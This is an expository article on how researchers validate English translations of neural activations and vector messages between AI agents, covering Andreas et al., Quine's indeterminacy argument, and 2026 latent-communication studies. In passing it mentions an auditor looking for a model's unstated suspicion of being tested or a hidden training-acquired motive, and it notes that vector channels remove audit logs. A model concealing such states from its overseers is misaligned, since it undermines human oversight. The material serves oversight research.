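# Validating translations of machine-internal messages when no ground truth exists

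## The problem of checking a translation with nothing to check it against

Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other current AI, compute entirely with numbers. A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each position in the text. In a large model, an activation holds several thousand numbers. Nobody chose what these numbers stand for. Their meaning is a by-product of training, which adjusted the network until its outputs were good. Researchers have built many procedures that turn activations into English sentences or short labels. Here, a *translator* is any such procedure, and the *target model* is the network under study. It is hard to find out whether a translator is right, because no dictionary of activations exists and nobody is fluent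 in them.

Some networks also send lists of numbers to one another. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) trained pairs of software agents to steer two cars across an intersection when neither agent could see the other's car. At every step, each agent sent the other a message of 64 numbers, whose meaning emerged from training on a shared reward. The agents might have learned to report their coordinates at every step, or to announce only when they entered and left the intersection. Either method would prevent crashes, and a person looking at the 64 numbers cannot tell which one the agents use.

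Language models now exchange messages of this sort too. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the final-layer activations of one model, rotates them into the space where a second model receives its input, and places them in front of the second model's prompt. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen methods for passing internal states between agents, which avoid the computing time and loss of detail involved in writing a message out and reading it back in. A single token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while the activation behind it has a raw capacity of more than 40,000, though a receiver may use very little of that. But vectors don't provide the audit log that a written exchange does.

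People who audit AI systems would like that log back. They would also like one for the inside of a single model, since a model's written answer may not mention everything that shaped it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes things an auditor might look for, such as a suspicion of being tested that the model never writes down, or a hidden motive it acquired in training. An auditor needs sentences rather than a list of active concepts because, as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

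Ordinary machine translation learns from parallel text, meaning documents that exist in both languages. Andreas and colleagues had no such text and no bilingual speakers to produce it. Pairing what a person says in a given traffic situation with the vector an agent sends in the same situation could produce false translations, because the person might announce a turn where the agent transmits its speed. The problem is worse for activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that they cannot check a reading such as "the model suspects a test" against *ground truth*, an independent record of what the activation means, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Researchers can train a translator on questions with known answers, such as what the hidden instructions in a prompt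 were, but they then have to hope that it also works on the questions they built it for, whose answers they don't know.

### What a translation can be true of

Suppose a translator turns an activation into the sentence "The user is asking about trademark compliance, and the model is about to refuse." That sentence can be true of the input, the activation, or the computation that follows without being true of all three.

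*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes claims about the transcript, claims settled by an activation, and claims about the whole run. Reading the transcript is enough to check whether the user asked about trademarks. An activation settles that question only if the claim is true of every run of the network that could have produced exactly those numbers. This may not hold even if the user did ask about trademarks, because an activation need not preserve every detail of the text before it. Claims about what the model computes, plans or intends concern the whole run, and neither the transcript nor the activation is enough to settle them. Experiments on an activation can test only how it affects later computation, meaning which outputs would change if the numbers were different.

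An activation can encode something that no later layer uses. For example, a prompt may contain a hint at the answer to a question, and the activation may carry the hint even though the model reached its answer without it. A translator can also appear accurate through *text inversion*, which means recovering the input text from the activation and then describing that text. Every sentence it writes may be true of the input but give an auditor no information beyond what is in the transcript. So when someone reports that a translator is accurate, it matters what the accuracy refers to.

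Finding that a translation makes sense does not show that it is accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation of a model is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A program that learns to imitate human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes a convincing but false account of why the model predicted it.

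Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment has no place in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to mark the explanation would not need it. Reference answers written by people have a similar defect. They encode what the model *should* have done, but a wrong output needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its output.

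That warning has become more important since 2020, because many translators of activations are now language models themselves, and a language model can write a plausible sentence about anything. Such a sentence is a *confabulation* when it is fluent, specific and false. Because every interpretation loses information and will be wrong on some input, Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs, than demand perfection. Their definition of faithfulness concerns a model's reasoning, so it has to be extended slightly to cover messages and activations. Here, a translation is faithful if its claims about what the message carries or does are true.

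### Quine's rival manuals

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described the extreme form of this problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is studying a language that no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that it means "rabbit". He tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and recording whether speakers assent or dissent. Even if the answers fit "rabbit" every time, they fit "undetached rabbit part" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" equally well, since wherever there is one of these there are the others. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at a part and a stage of it. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he would first have to decide which native phrase means "is the same as". A rival who translates that phrase as "is a stage of the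 same animal" will take the same answers as proof that gavagais are rabbit stages. Two complete translation manuals can therefore fit everything the speakers say or would say and still contradict each other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* distinguishes a modest claim about translation from a bold one. The modest claim is that two translations can assign different referents to a sentence's words while the sentence as a whole comes to the same. If a translator changes what the nouns refer to and makes a matching change in the predicates, the two changes cancel. Quine thought this had a trivial proof. The bold claim is that two translation manuals could render whole sentences in ways that differ in what they convey, and both still be correct. This claim has no natural examples, and in later work Quine called it a conjecture. The modest claim is enough to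 show that a test that checks only the combined effect of errors cannot detect errors that offset each other.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) likens Quine's linguist to engineers who try to work out what a machine's categories designate. The engineers have better access to what they are interpreting. Chalmers recalls two thought experiments from the 1970s. Donald Davidson gave his interpreter only a person's behavior to go on, while David Lewis gave his interpreter all the physical facts about a man named Karl and asked him to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Someone translating activations is much closer to Lewis's interpreter, since she can inspect every number, overwrite one and run the network again. Quine would probably not have thought this access settled the matter. He granted that a bilingual's private pairing of sentences may be somewhere in the nerves,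 but replied that a second bilingual could have an incompatible pairing and still be disposed to speak each language in the same way. Still, Quine's linguist could not overwrite a state, and doing so makes some wrong translation manuals much easier to catch.

### Four tests

Without ground truth, researchers fall back on indirect evidence, most of it from four kinds of test.

In a *substitution test*, one replaces the message with its translation and checks whether the receiver behaves as before. A test of *predictive sufficiency* checks whether the translation alone is enough to predict or rebuild the original message or activation. If someone can recover the original numbers from a sentence, the sentence must contain their information in some form.

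An *intervention test* changes the internal state based on the translation and checks whether behavior changes as the translation implies. In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a translation suggested that a model was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They rewrote the translation to be about a mouse and converted the edit into a change in the activation. When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Finally, *translator agreement* means that separately built translators give the same reading of the same message.

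Substitution and intervention give evidence about what a state does, and predictive sufficiency gives evidence about what it encodes. Agreement between translators is harder to classify, because two translators can agree when both are right or when both have inherited the same mistake.

### Four symbols and four translators

An example small enough to check by hand shows what errors a test can miss. A sender sees one object, which is red or blue and stands on the left or right. All four combinations are equally likely. The sender sends one of four symbols: W for red on the left, X for red on the right, Y for blue on the left, and Z for blue on the right. The receiver presses a red or blue button to match the object's color and ignores the side. For the test, the receiver also accepts English, and it guesses when a sentence names no color.

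Four translators each receive the symbol W. The full translator correctly writes "a red object on the left". The color-only translator writes "a red object". The swapped translator, which always reverses "left" and "right", writes "a red object on the right". The constant translator writes "there is an object", as it does for every symbol.

| Translator | Substitution (right button) | Rebuilding the symbol | Intervention on color | Agreement with the full translator | Comparison with what the sender saw |
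|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 100% | passes | – | true |
| Color-only | 100% | 50% | passes | agrees, omits side | true, omits side |
| Swapped | 100% | 100%, if the partner knows the swap | passes | contradicts it on side | true on color, false on side |
| Constant | 50% | 25% | nothing to edit | no contradiction | true and empty |

The swapped translator makes a false claim in every sentence but still passes the substitution test, because the receiver never uses the information about side. A substitution test can only catch errors about things the receiver acts on. If the receiver also had a lever to pull left or right, "on the right" would make it pull the wrong way every time. But the test would still miss the error if the receiver had learned English from the swapped translator, because it would then take "right" to mean left.

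The same thing happens in rebuilding. A partner trained alongside the swapped translator learns that "a red object on the right" goes with W, so it recovers the symbol perfectly. The pair has a *private code*, wording that works as a signal between them whatever it means in English. Denamganaï proves the general version, that a consistent relabeling which the partner undoes leaves every reconstruction score unchanged. An outsider who took the English at face value would rebuild X instead of W and be wrong every time. But the outsider would already have to know that X goes with red objects on the right, and could only have learned this from someone who had looked at what the sender sees.

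Intervening on the message doesn't expose the swapped translator either. If we change "red" to "blue" in its sentence, its dictionary gives Y for "a blue object on the right", and the receiver presses the blue button when sent Y, as predicted. If we change the side instead, the button stays the same under both the swapped dictionary and the correct one, which shows that the receiver doesn't use the side. The color-only translator therefore omits half of what the symbol encodes, but nothing that affects what the receiver does. The full translator's sentence is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the side contributed to the receiver pressing red.

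The swapped translator's output contradicts the full translator's on every message, so at least one of them is wrong about the side, but the comparison doesn't show which. Comparing the swapped translator with a second one that had the same swap would have shown no contradiction.

Comparing the swapped translator's claim with the scene shows that the claim is false, because the object was on the left. But this check alone would pass the constant translator, because "there is an object" is always true. Denamganaï addresses this by scoring both whether a claim is true and how informative it is, measured as the negative logarithm of the share of cases in which it holds. In base 2, "a red object on the left" is true in a quarter of cases and scores 2 bits, "a red object" scores 1, and "there is an object" scores 0.

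The swap is a much cruder error than the rivalry between Quine's translation manuals. His manuals fit all possible evidence, whereas the swap fits only the evidence from the receiver and the partner, and can be refuted by looking at the object. A claim that a model privately suspects a test can't be checked this way, because there is no object to look at. Andreas and colleagues did have something to check against, because a game keeps a record of what each player saw. They used that record both to build their translator, by matching the beliefs that messages induce in a listener, and to test it.

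## Agents in coordination games, translated by matching beliefs

Andreas and colleagues define the meaning of a message as what a receiver would conclude from it about the sender's situation. A vector and an English phrase therefore mean the same thing if a receiver who understood both would draw the same conclusions from either.

### The agents and the games

Each agent is a recurrent network that keeps a memory vector from one step to the next. At every step it takes in its observation, its memory and the other agent's last message. From these it computes a new memory, a new message and an estimated payoff for each action. Because the messages are numbers, the training signal can pass back through them from receiver to sender, which is how the private language forms.

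Andreas and colleagues used three games. In the colors game, both players see two colors, but only the sender knows which is the target, and the receiver must pick it out from the message. The birds game works the same way with photographs of birds. The driving game at the intersection runs over many steps. For colors and birds, the researchers took their English from existing datasets of color names and bird descriptions. For driving, they paid pairs of online workers to play, recorded close to 400 games with more than 2,000 messages, and held out 100 games for testing.

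One can create the missing parallel text by placing an agent in the situations where people spoke and finding the phrase people used most often when the agent sent a given vector. Andreas and colleagues used this as their baseline and called it the direct method. Slides for a talk they prepared show that the method tends to pick phrases like "not sure", "dunno" and "yes", which give the receiver almost no information. People type these phrases in all sorts of situations, so they are common even where the agent sends a very specific vector.

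### What a message makes a receiver believe or do

There are two natural ways to define a message's meaning without a dictionary. One is by the belief it produces in a receiver about the sender's situation, which linguists would call semantic. The other is by the action it produces, which they would call pragmatic. Andreas and colleagues use a small example to show that the two definitions are not always equivalent.

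Suppose the target is equally likely to be a large hexagon, a small octagon or a large triangle. The receiver must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. One language has a word for each shape, while a second has only "many", for shapes with many sides, and "few", for shapes with few. How should a translator translate "hexagon" into the second language?

"Many" is true of the hexagon, but it is also true of the octagon, so the receiver can't tell which lever to pull. "Few" is false of the hexagon, but it gets the right result every time because the only shape with few sides is large. A translator designed only to produce the right action should therefore choose the false word. Andreas and colleagues chose the semantic definition because they wanted people to have true beliefs about the agents, and accepted that this might reduce the reward.

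To turn the definition into a procedure, write *s* for what the sender observes, *c* for what the receiver observes, and *z* for the message. The receiver knows how likely each combination of *s* and *c* is in the game. If it also knows how often a sender in situation *s* would send *z*, then Bayes' rule gives its belief about *s* after the message arrives:

β(z, c) = p(s | z, c) = p(z | s) · p(s, c) / Σ p(z | s′) · p(s′, c)

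The sum runs over every situation *s′* the sender might be in, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the shape game, each shape starts with probability 1/3. A sender says "many" with probability 1 for the hexagon and the octagon, and 0 for the triangle, so a receiver who hears "many" assigns probability 1/2 to the hexagon, 1/2 to the octagon and 0 to the triangle. A receiver who hears "hexagon" in the richer language assigns probability 1 to the hexagon.

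The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second belief is from the first:

KL(β(z, c) ‖ β(z′, c)) = Σ p(s | z, c) · log [ p(s | z, c) / p(s | z′, c) ]

The divergence is zero when the two beliefs are identical. For "hexagon" translated as "many", only the hexagon contributes to the sum, and the result is 1 × log(1 / ½) = log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). This equals one bit, so the receiver has lost as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question can give. For "hexagon" translated as "few", the divergence is infinite because the receiver gives the true shape a probability of zero.

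Two messages can produce the same belief in one context and different beliefs in another. "Orange" and "orange with a black face" are equally good if the other bird is blue, but not if the other bird is orange all over. So the translation score *q*(z, z′) is the KL divergence between the resulting beliefs, averaged over situations and weighted most toward those where a sender would be likely to use both messages. A vector's translation is the phrase with the lowest score.

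Nobody can sum over every possible pair of bird photographs, so the algorithm samples:

1. Draw a pair of observations, one for the sender and one for the receiver, as the game would deal them.
2. Keep the receiver's observation and draw some distractors, which are other situations the sender could have been in.
3. Work out how likely the vector is in the true situation and in each distractor, and scale these numbers to sum to 1. This gives the belief that the vector produces. Do the same for the candidate phrase.
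4. Compute the divergence between the two beliefs.
5. Repeat for many samples, take the weighted average, and choose the phrase for which it is smallest.

Step 3 requires the probability that a sender sends each message in each situation. Andreas and colleagues estimated this for people by fitting a small network that predicts words and phrases from observations, and for agents by fitting a similar network to imitate the agent's messages. The second network's input includes the agent's current observation but not its memory, so it treats messages as if they depended only on that observation. This is harmless in the colors and birds games, but in the driving game the method can't recover anything a message conveys about earlier steps.

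The method also always returns a phrase from a fixed set. If the agents were exchanging speeds and no person had ever mentioned speed, the algorithm would still return the phrase with the least bad score, and only that score would indicate a poor match.

### What a good score guarantees

Andreas and colleagues chose translations by matching beliefs, and they also bounded how much expected reward this could lose. Their Proposition 1 covers a simplified game with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1. The receiver is rational, meaning it takes the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If *q*(z, z′) is at most *D*, then replacing *z* with its translation *z′* lowers expected reward by at most √(2D).

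The proof uses a second measure of distance, total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the same set of situations. Here δ is the total variation distance between β(z, c) and β(z′, c). By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least 2δ². Averaging over contexts gives D ≥ 2 × (average of δ²). The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so D ≥ 2 × (average of δ)², and the average δ is at most √(D/2).

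Now let *u* be the action a receiver would take on hearing the original message, and *u′* the action it takes on hearing the translation. For any fixed action, swapping one belief for the other changes the expected reward by at most δ, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. This gives a chain of three steps:

- The expected reward of *u* under the original belief is at most its expected reward under the translated belief, plus δ.
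- Under the translated belief, *u′* does at least as well as *u*, because a rational receiver chose it.
- The expected reward of *u′* under the translated belief is at most its expected reward under the original belief, plus another δ.

So *u* beats *u′* by at most 2δ under the original belief, which is the one that matters because the sender sent *z*. Averaged over contexts, the loss is at most 2 × √(D/2) = √(2D).

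(The published proof weights contexts in one way when it bounds δ and in another when it adds up rewards. The two agree if the receiver's observation is independent of the sender's. Otherwise the argument needs a little repair.)

The bound is quite weak. Rewards can't fall by more than 1, and √(2*D*) reaches 1 when *D* is 0.5 nats, so the bound is uninformative above that point. In the hexagon example, *D* is 0.69 nats. The proposition guarantees a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum reward only when *D* is 0.005 nats or less. The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound, but one has to measure it to know.

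Proposition 2 concerns people who play in different ways. For example, some drivers might report their position in absolute coordinates and others relative to the intersection. Suppose the groups never use the same messages and the agents' strategy exactly matches one group's, so that *q* is zero for that group's phrases and above zero for all others. Since zero is the lowest possible score, the algorithm then translates every vector into that group's phrases, however small the group is. The direct method doesn't guarantee this, because it favors whatever most people say. But the proposition assumes that somebody plays as the agents do, which may well be false when the agents invented their own strategy.

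### How well the translations worked

In the main test, Andreas and colleagues gave a receiver a translated message and two situations, and the receiver had to pick the sender's. Random guessing would score 0.50. The receiver was an agent for translations from English to vectors, and a "model human" for translations from vectors to English. The model human was a simple program that scored how well a bag of words fit a situation.

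| Game | Direction | Random phrase | Direct method | Belief matching | Same receiver, no translation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | vectors to English | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colors | English to vectors | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds | vectors to English | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Birds | English to vectors | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving | vectors to English | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
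| Driving | English to vectors | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Belief matching scores highest in every row. For colors, the model human did slightly better with the agents' translated messages than with messages that people wrote. Andreas and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had found a better strategy than people use. The translations look reasonable. The best candidates for one color vector were "magenta", "hot", "rose", "violet" and "purple", and for another "olive", "puke", "pea", "grey" and "brown".

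The driving result is much less convincing, because a score of 0.57 is not far above a coin flip. The model human also agreed with real people only 83% of the time on colors and 77% on birds and driving. It learned from the same kind of human data as the translator, so the two could share some mistakes about how people use words. Still, the translator was tested against a record of what the sender saw, and most translators of activations never get such a test.

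Andreas and colleagues also ran a substitution test on the driving game. They replayed a person's recorded moves and messages, translated the messages into vectors, and had an agent drive the other car. The replayed driver was "deaf" because a recording can't react. The reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with the direct method, and 1.35 with phrases matched at random. Two agents sharing their own language earned 1.93. Completion rates differed little: 67% for belief matching, 67% for the direct method, 64% for random translation, and 71% for two agents together.

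The completion rate is only seven percentage points lower with a translator that picks messages at random than with no translator, so it is almost useless for judging translations. The test also covers only translation from English to vectors, but an auditor who wants to know what the agents are telling each other needs vectors translated into English.

### How a wrong translation passes a substitution test

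By Proposition 1, if the translation gives the receiver nearly the right belief, the receiver will act nearly as well. The converse does not hold in general, so unchanged behavior in a substitution test does not show that a translation is correct. Replacing "hexagon" with "few", for example, does not change what the receiver does with the lever, even though the two words have different meanings.

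A translation passes most easily when the task doesn't depend on what the translation got wrong. Such tasks are common among the newer systems in which language models pass internal states to each other. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) audited LatentMAS, a system that hands over the sender's key-value cache, which is the set of numbers each layer stores about earlier tokens for use in processing later ones. They replaced the cache for one problem with the cache for a different problem. With the model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the receiver got 93.68% right with either cache. If the wrong cache didn't lower accuracy, a false English description of the cache wouldn't either.

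They then built a task the receiver couldn't do alone. The sender saw four made-up pairings, each of a nonsense name with a nonsense signal word, and only the receiver saw the question about which name went with which word. The receiver now scored 100% with the correct cache and about 11% with the wrong one. Across five models, using the wrong cache lowered the score by 61 to 91 points. The relay was the same as in the mathematics problems, but here the receiver needed it. We would learn hardly anything about a translator from a substitution test on the mathematics problems, while the same test on the nonsense pairings would at least catch a translator that got the pairings wrong.

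Some receivers don't use the messages they get. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish *positive signaling*, where a message is related to what its sender sees or does, from *positive listening*, where the message changes what the receiver does. They found that positive signaling can occur without positive listening.

The agents played simple games in which each player's payoff depended on both players' actions, and the payoffs changed randomly every round. Both agents saw the payoffs, sent each other one symbol and then acted at the same time. After training, the messages looked meaningful because they carried information about the sender's next action. In games with two actions per player, the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action was about 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Plots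 of the agents' behavior also seemed to show one of them clearly announcing its move.

Then Lowe and colleagues intervened on the messages. Changing the message had practically no effect on the other agent's choice in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. They also trained agents whose messages were scrambled before delivery, so that no information could get through. These agents earned about the same reward (1.42 against 1.43), and their messages predicted their actions just as well. This happened because one set of layers produced both the action and the message. These layers had learned to sort situations by which action to take, so the message correlated with the action by accident. With separate networks for actions and messages, the correlation almost disappeared.

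Translating one of these symbols as "I will take the first action" would be right about the sender more often than chance. But because the receiver ignores the symbol, the substitution test would pass that translation, its opposite and an unrelated sentence. Any substitution test should therefore start by showing that changing the message changes what the receiver does. Lowe and colleagues propose measuring this with the *causal influence of communication*, which is the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action when the message is varied in a fixed situation.

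Other receivers can work out for themselves what a message would have told them. Lowe and colleagues found that the payoffs in their games already revealed about as much about the other player's next move as the messages did. Language models can do something similar. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) compared the sender's message in the LatentMAS relay with one the receiver had generated for itself, using the same interface and the same amount of computation. On GSM8K with the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the sender's message did 5.17 points better than a message about a different problem, but no better than the receiver's own. The content of the sender's message was useful, but the receiver could have produced something just as useful without a partner.

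The same experiment has an awkward result for anyone who judges a channel by total accuracy. Adding the message changed accuracy by only −1.00 points. This small number was the sum of two larger ones: receiving a message about any problem at all cost 6.17 points, and having it be about the right problem gained back 5.17. Someone who removed the message and saw almost no change would conclude that it didn't matter, and would be wrong. (With Qwen3-8B the two estimates changed sign, and there were only 60 problems, so the sizes shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

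A receiver compensates more completely when it keeps training on the substitute, as did the receiver in the four-symbol example that learned its English from the swapped translator. Real receivers are flexible enough for this. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a receiver from the LLaMA family on activations from a Qwen model, whose internal format is quite different. It completed 71% of its tasks, the same as a LLaMA receiver trained on LLaMA activations. In a substitution test, one should therefore freeze the receiver before putting in the translation.

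### Replacing hidden states with text

An auditor would most like to see a substitution test in which English replaces a hidden-state message between language models. Du and colleagues came close to running it. Their sender writes a plan for a task in ALFWorld, a simulated environment where an agent acts step by step. The receiver gets the final-layer activations for the plan's tokens instead of the text. In one comparison, Du and colleagues gave the receiver the written plan instead.

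On kinds of task seen in training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen receiver had a success rate of 70.5% with the activations and 64.3% with the text. Its success rate was 62.1% with no message and 61.4% with activations from a different task. The text therefore kept about a quarter of the activations' benefit over no message. On unseen tasks it kept less than a tenth, though the activations' benefit was also smaller.

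The text may have failed partly because it was in the wrong format for a receiver that had learned to work with activations, so this result isn't a reliable measure of how much of the message English leaves out. Du and colleagues do think that activations preserve alternative plans that the text drops. Text wasn't completely foreign to the receiver, since its training included some messages in which the plan's ordinary token embeddings replaced part or all of the activations. But a model of the same kind that trained on written plans from the start reached 67.1%, which suggests that the plan contained more useful information than this receiver extracted.

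The results for a smaller receiver, with half a billion parameters, support the same conclusion. Du and colleagues also gave it activations after a random rotation, which keeps their overall statistics but scrambles the content. On seen tasks, the receiver succeeded 61.2% of the time with the real activations, 59.0% with the rotated ones, 54.5% with the sender's written plan and 50.5% with no message. Scrambled activations in a familiar format helped more than a readable plan, so this receiver's success rate did not measure how faithful the message was. The larger receiver did worse with rotated activations than with no message, so scrambled activations don't always help.

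Peng and colleagues, whose StateBridge system also passes final-layer activations, ran the same four-agent pipeline with text messages and with activations. With Qwen3-4B, the pipeline averaged 78.9% across five benchmarks using text and 82.4% using activations, and it scored 89.8% on GSM8K with either method. The text agents wrote and read their own messages, so the experiment compares two ways of working together. The researchers did not translate a particular vector into a sentence and check whether the sentence could replace it.

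Substitution can therefore reject a true translation as well as accept a false one. Deleting the message is an even less reliable comparison. Lowe and colleagues warned in 2019 that setting messages to zero may break a network because it has never received such an input, and Cheng and colleagues later measured this effect on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Filling the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, while using a real cache from the wrong question lowered it by 0.4, which was indistinguishable from no effect. A test using only zeros would have suggested that the receiver relied heavily on information in the cache about the question.

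### Swapping one message for another

Swapping in a message from another example avoids this problem, because that message is as well-formed as the right one. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) uses such swaps with diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and revise it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. In the paper's system, two of these models work on their own drafts and exchange four vectors of 128 numbers each. The models are frozen, and only a small adapter that writes and reads the vectors is trained.

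The most natural of the tests used 1,000 science questions, each with eight possible answers and each requiring two facts to be combined. Each agent got one of the two facts, mixed with four irrelevant ones. The receiving agent answered 80.8% of the questions correctly with the right messages, 72.6% with no messages, and 46.8% with messages from a different question.

The 34-point gap between right and wrong messages is strong evidence that the receiver uses their content. A channel that helped only by adding computation, or by putting the receiver into a generally better state, would have worked equally well with the wrong message. But the gap overstates how useful the messages are, because the right message improved on silence by only 8.2 points. The other 25.8 points are the harm done by the wrong message. Training may also contribute to this kind of sensitivity. In another task, Gazzaev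 and colleagues explicitly trained the channel to make right and wrong messages produce different results, and Du and colleagues did the same with their receiver. When Du and colleagues left out that part of the training, the receiver learned to ignore the messages.

A correct translation of one of these messages might be the fact that the sender held, such as a statement about what some animal eats, or it might be "the answer is C". The second reading is a serious possibility because Gazzaev and colleagues trained the encoder partly by having a classifier predict the answer label from the message. The swap results are equally consistent with both readings, since a message from another question would mislead the receiver whether it conveyed a fact about that question or the wrong letter.

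Swapping messages between questions that have the same answer letter but depend on different facts could show whether the vectors carry the letter or the fact. The swap should hurt performance if they carry the fact, but not if they carry only the letter. Gazzaev and colleagues always took the replacement message from a question with a different answer. That was the right choice for showing that the receiver uses the content, but it doesn't show what the content is.

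More targeted swaps narrow down what the message encodes. In an artificial task on a smaller model, one experiment changed a single fact that the sender saw and left the receiver's input unchanged. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it moved to the answer that followed from the new fact. In another task, one agent knew which of ten slots was wanted and the other held a table of codes for the slots. Changing the table entry moved the final answer to the new code every time. These results show that the message depends on the changed fact and that the receiver acts on the difference, but they don't settle whether the vector encodes the fact itself or a conclusion that the sender had already drawn from it.

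Gazzaev and colleagues correctly argue that they can show the vectors carry content relevant to the decision without translating them into sentences. Researchers run similar swaps inside a single network, where they can exchange one part of an internal state at a time. But swaps don't produce translations, and can only rule out proposed ones that predict the wrong change in behavior. Andreas and colleagues could go further because they knew what the sender was looking at. Later attempts to translate invented languages from unpaired text alone don't use that information.

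## An invented agent language, judged by its translation alone

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained a translator on a collection of agent messages and a collection of English sentences, with nothing showing which message went with which sentence.

### Learning from two unpaired collections

This can work because some word patterns are the same in both languages. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. The English collection contains "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small crustaceans), and the Welsh collection contains "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". Someone who knows no Welsh can see that "bwytaodd" is in every sentence,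 like "eat". "Siarc" probably means "shark", because it is the only Welsh word that occurs twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English. "Eog" is then probably "salmon", because it occurs alongside "siarc", and that leaves "herring" for "bennog".

Levy and colleagues used a neural network to find such patterns. They took a language model already trained on English and trained it further on agent messages and English image captions, so that one network represented both languages. They gave it two tasks. In *denoising*, the network restores sentences that have missing or misplaced words. In *back-translation*, it attempts to translate a caption into the agent language, then learns to recover the original caption from that attempt. It does the same starting from agent messages. Because the target is always a real caption or message, the network learns to write fluent captions whether or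 not they fit the messages.

### Four games and their scores

The agents played a referential game. A sender saw a photo and sent six symbols from a set of 64, and a receiver used them to pick the photo out of ten. The photos came from MSCOCO, a collection of about 117,000 images, each with five human-written captions that the agents never saw.

Levy and colleagues made the game harder or easier by changing the nine wrong photos. They scored the translations mainly with BLEU and the CLIP score. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference text. The references were the photo's five captions, and only the best match counted. The CLIP score comes from a separate network that rates how well a text fits a picture.

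| Messages from | Wrong photos | Receiver correct | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random game | any photos | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category game | one from each of nine other categories | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory game | related things, such as a cow for a giraffe | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Category game | the same thing, such as other giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
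| Untrained agents | – | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | – | – | 5.65 | – |

Human-written captions had a CLIP score of 0.29, so even the best agent language closed less than a third of the gap between the untrained agents and the human captions. Levy and colleagues had expected harder games to produce more detailed messages that would be easier to translate. But in the category game, the hardest one, the agents used the smallest share of the available symbols. The researchers suspect that these agents relied on simple visual features such as camera angle, background or object size.

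### What the captions can check

A caption is a reference description of the photo, but the message may convey something else about it. In the category game, when the target photo shows a giraffe, every wrong photo does too, so the word "giraffe" would not help the receiver. If the message means "low camera angle, bright background", a faithful translation would score badly because captions rarely mention such things. A translator that has learned which scenes tend to go with that message, and writes a typical caption for them, would score better. It would also struggle to write anything else, since captions were the only English it had to match to the messages.

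The messages carry some information about the subject of the photo. In a separate test on the inter-category game, Levy and colleagues guessed each photo's category from its message by choosing the category that most often went with that message. This gave an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false guesses) of 0.643 over 12 categories. The translations' finer details are less reliable. Even among the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, a man in a black shirt became "a person in a blue shirt", and a laptop with a second monitor became "a laptop and a mouse". Levy and colleagues think the system adds such details because it has learned how long a caption usually is.

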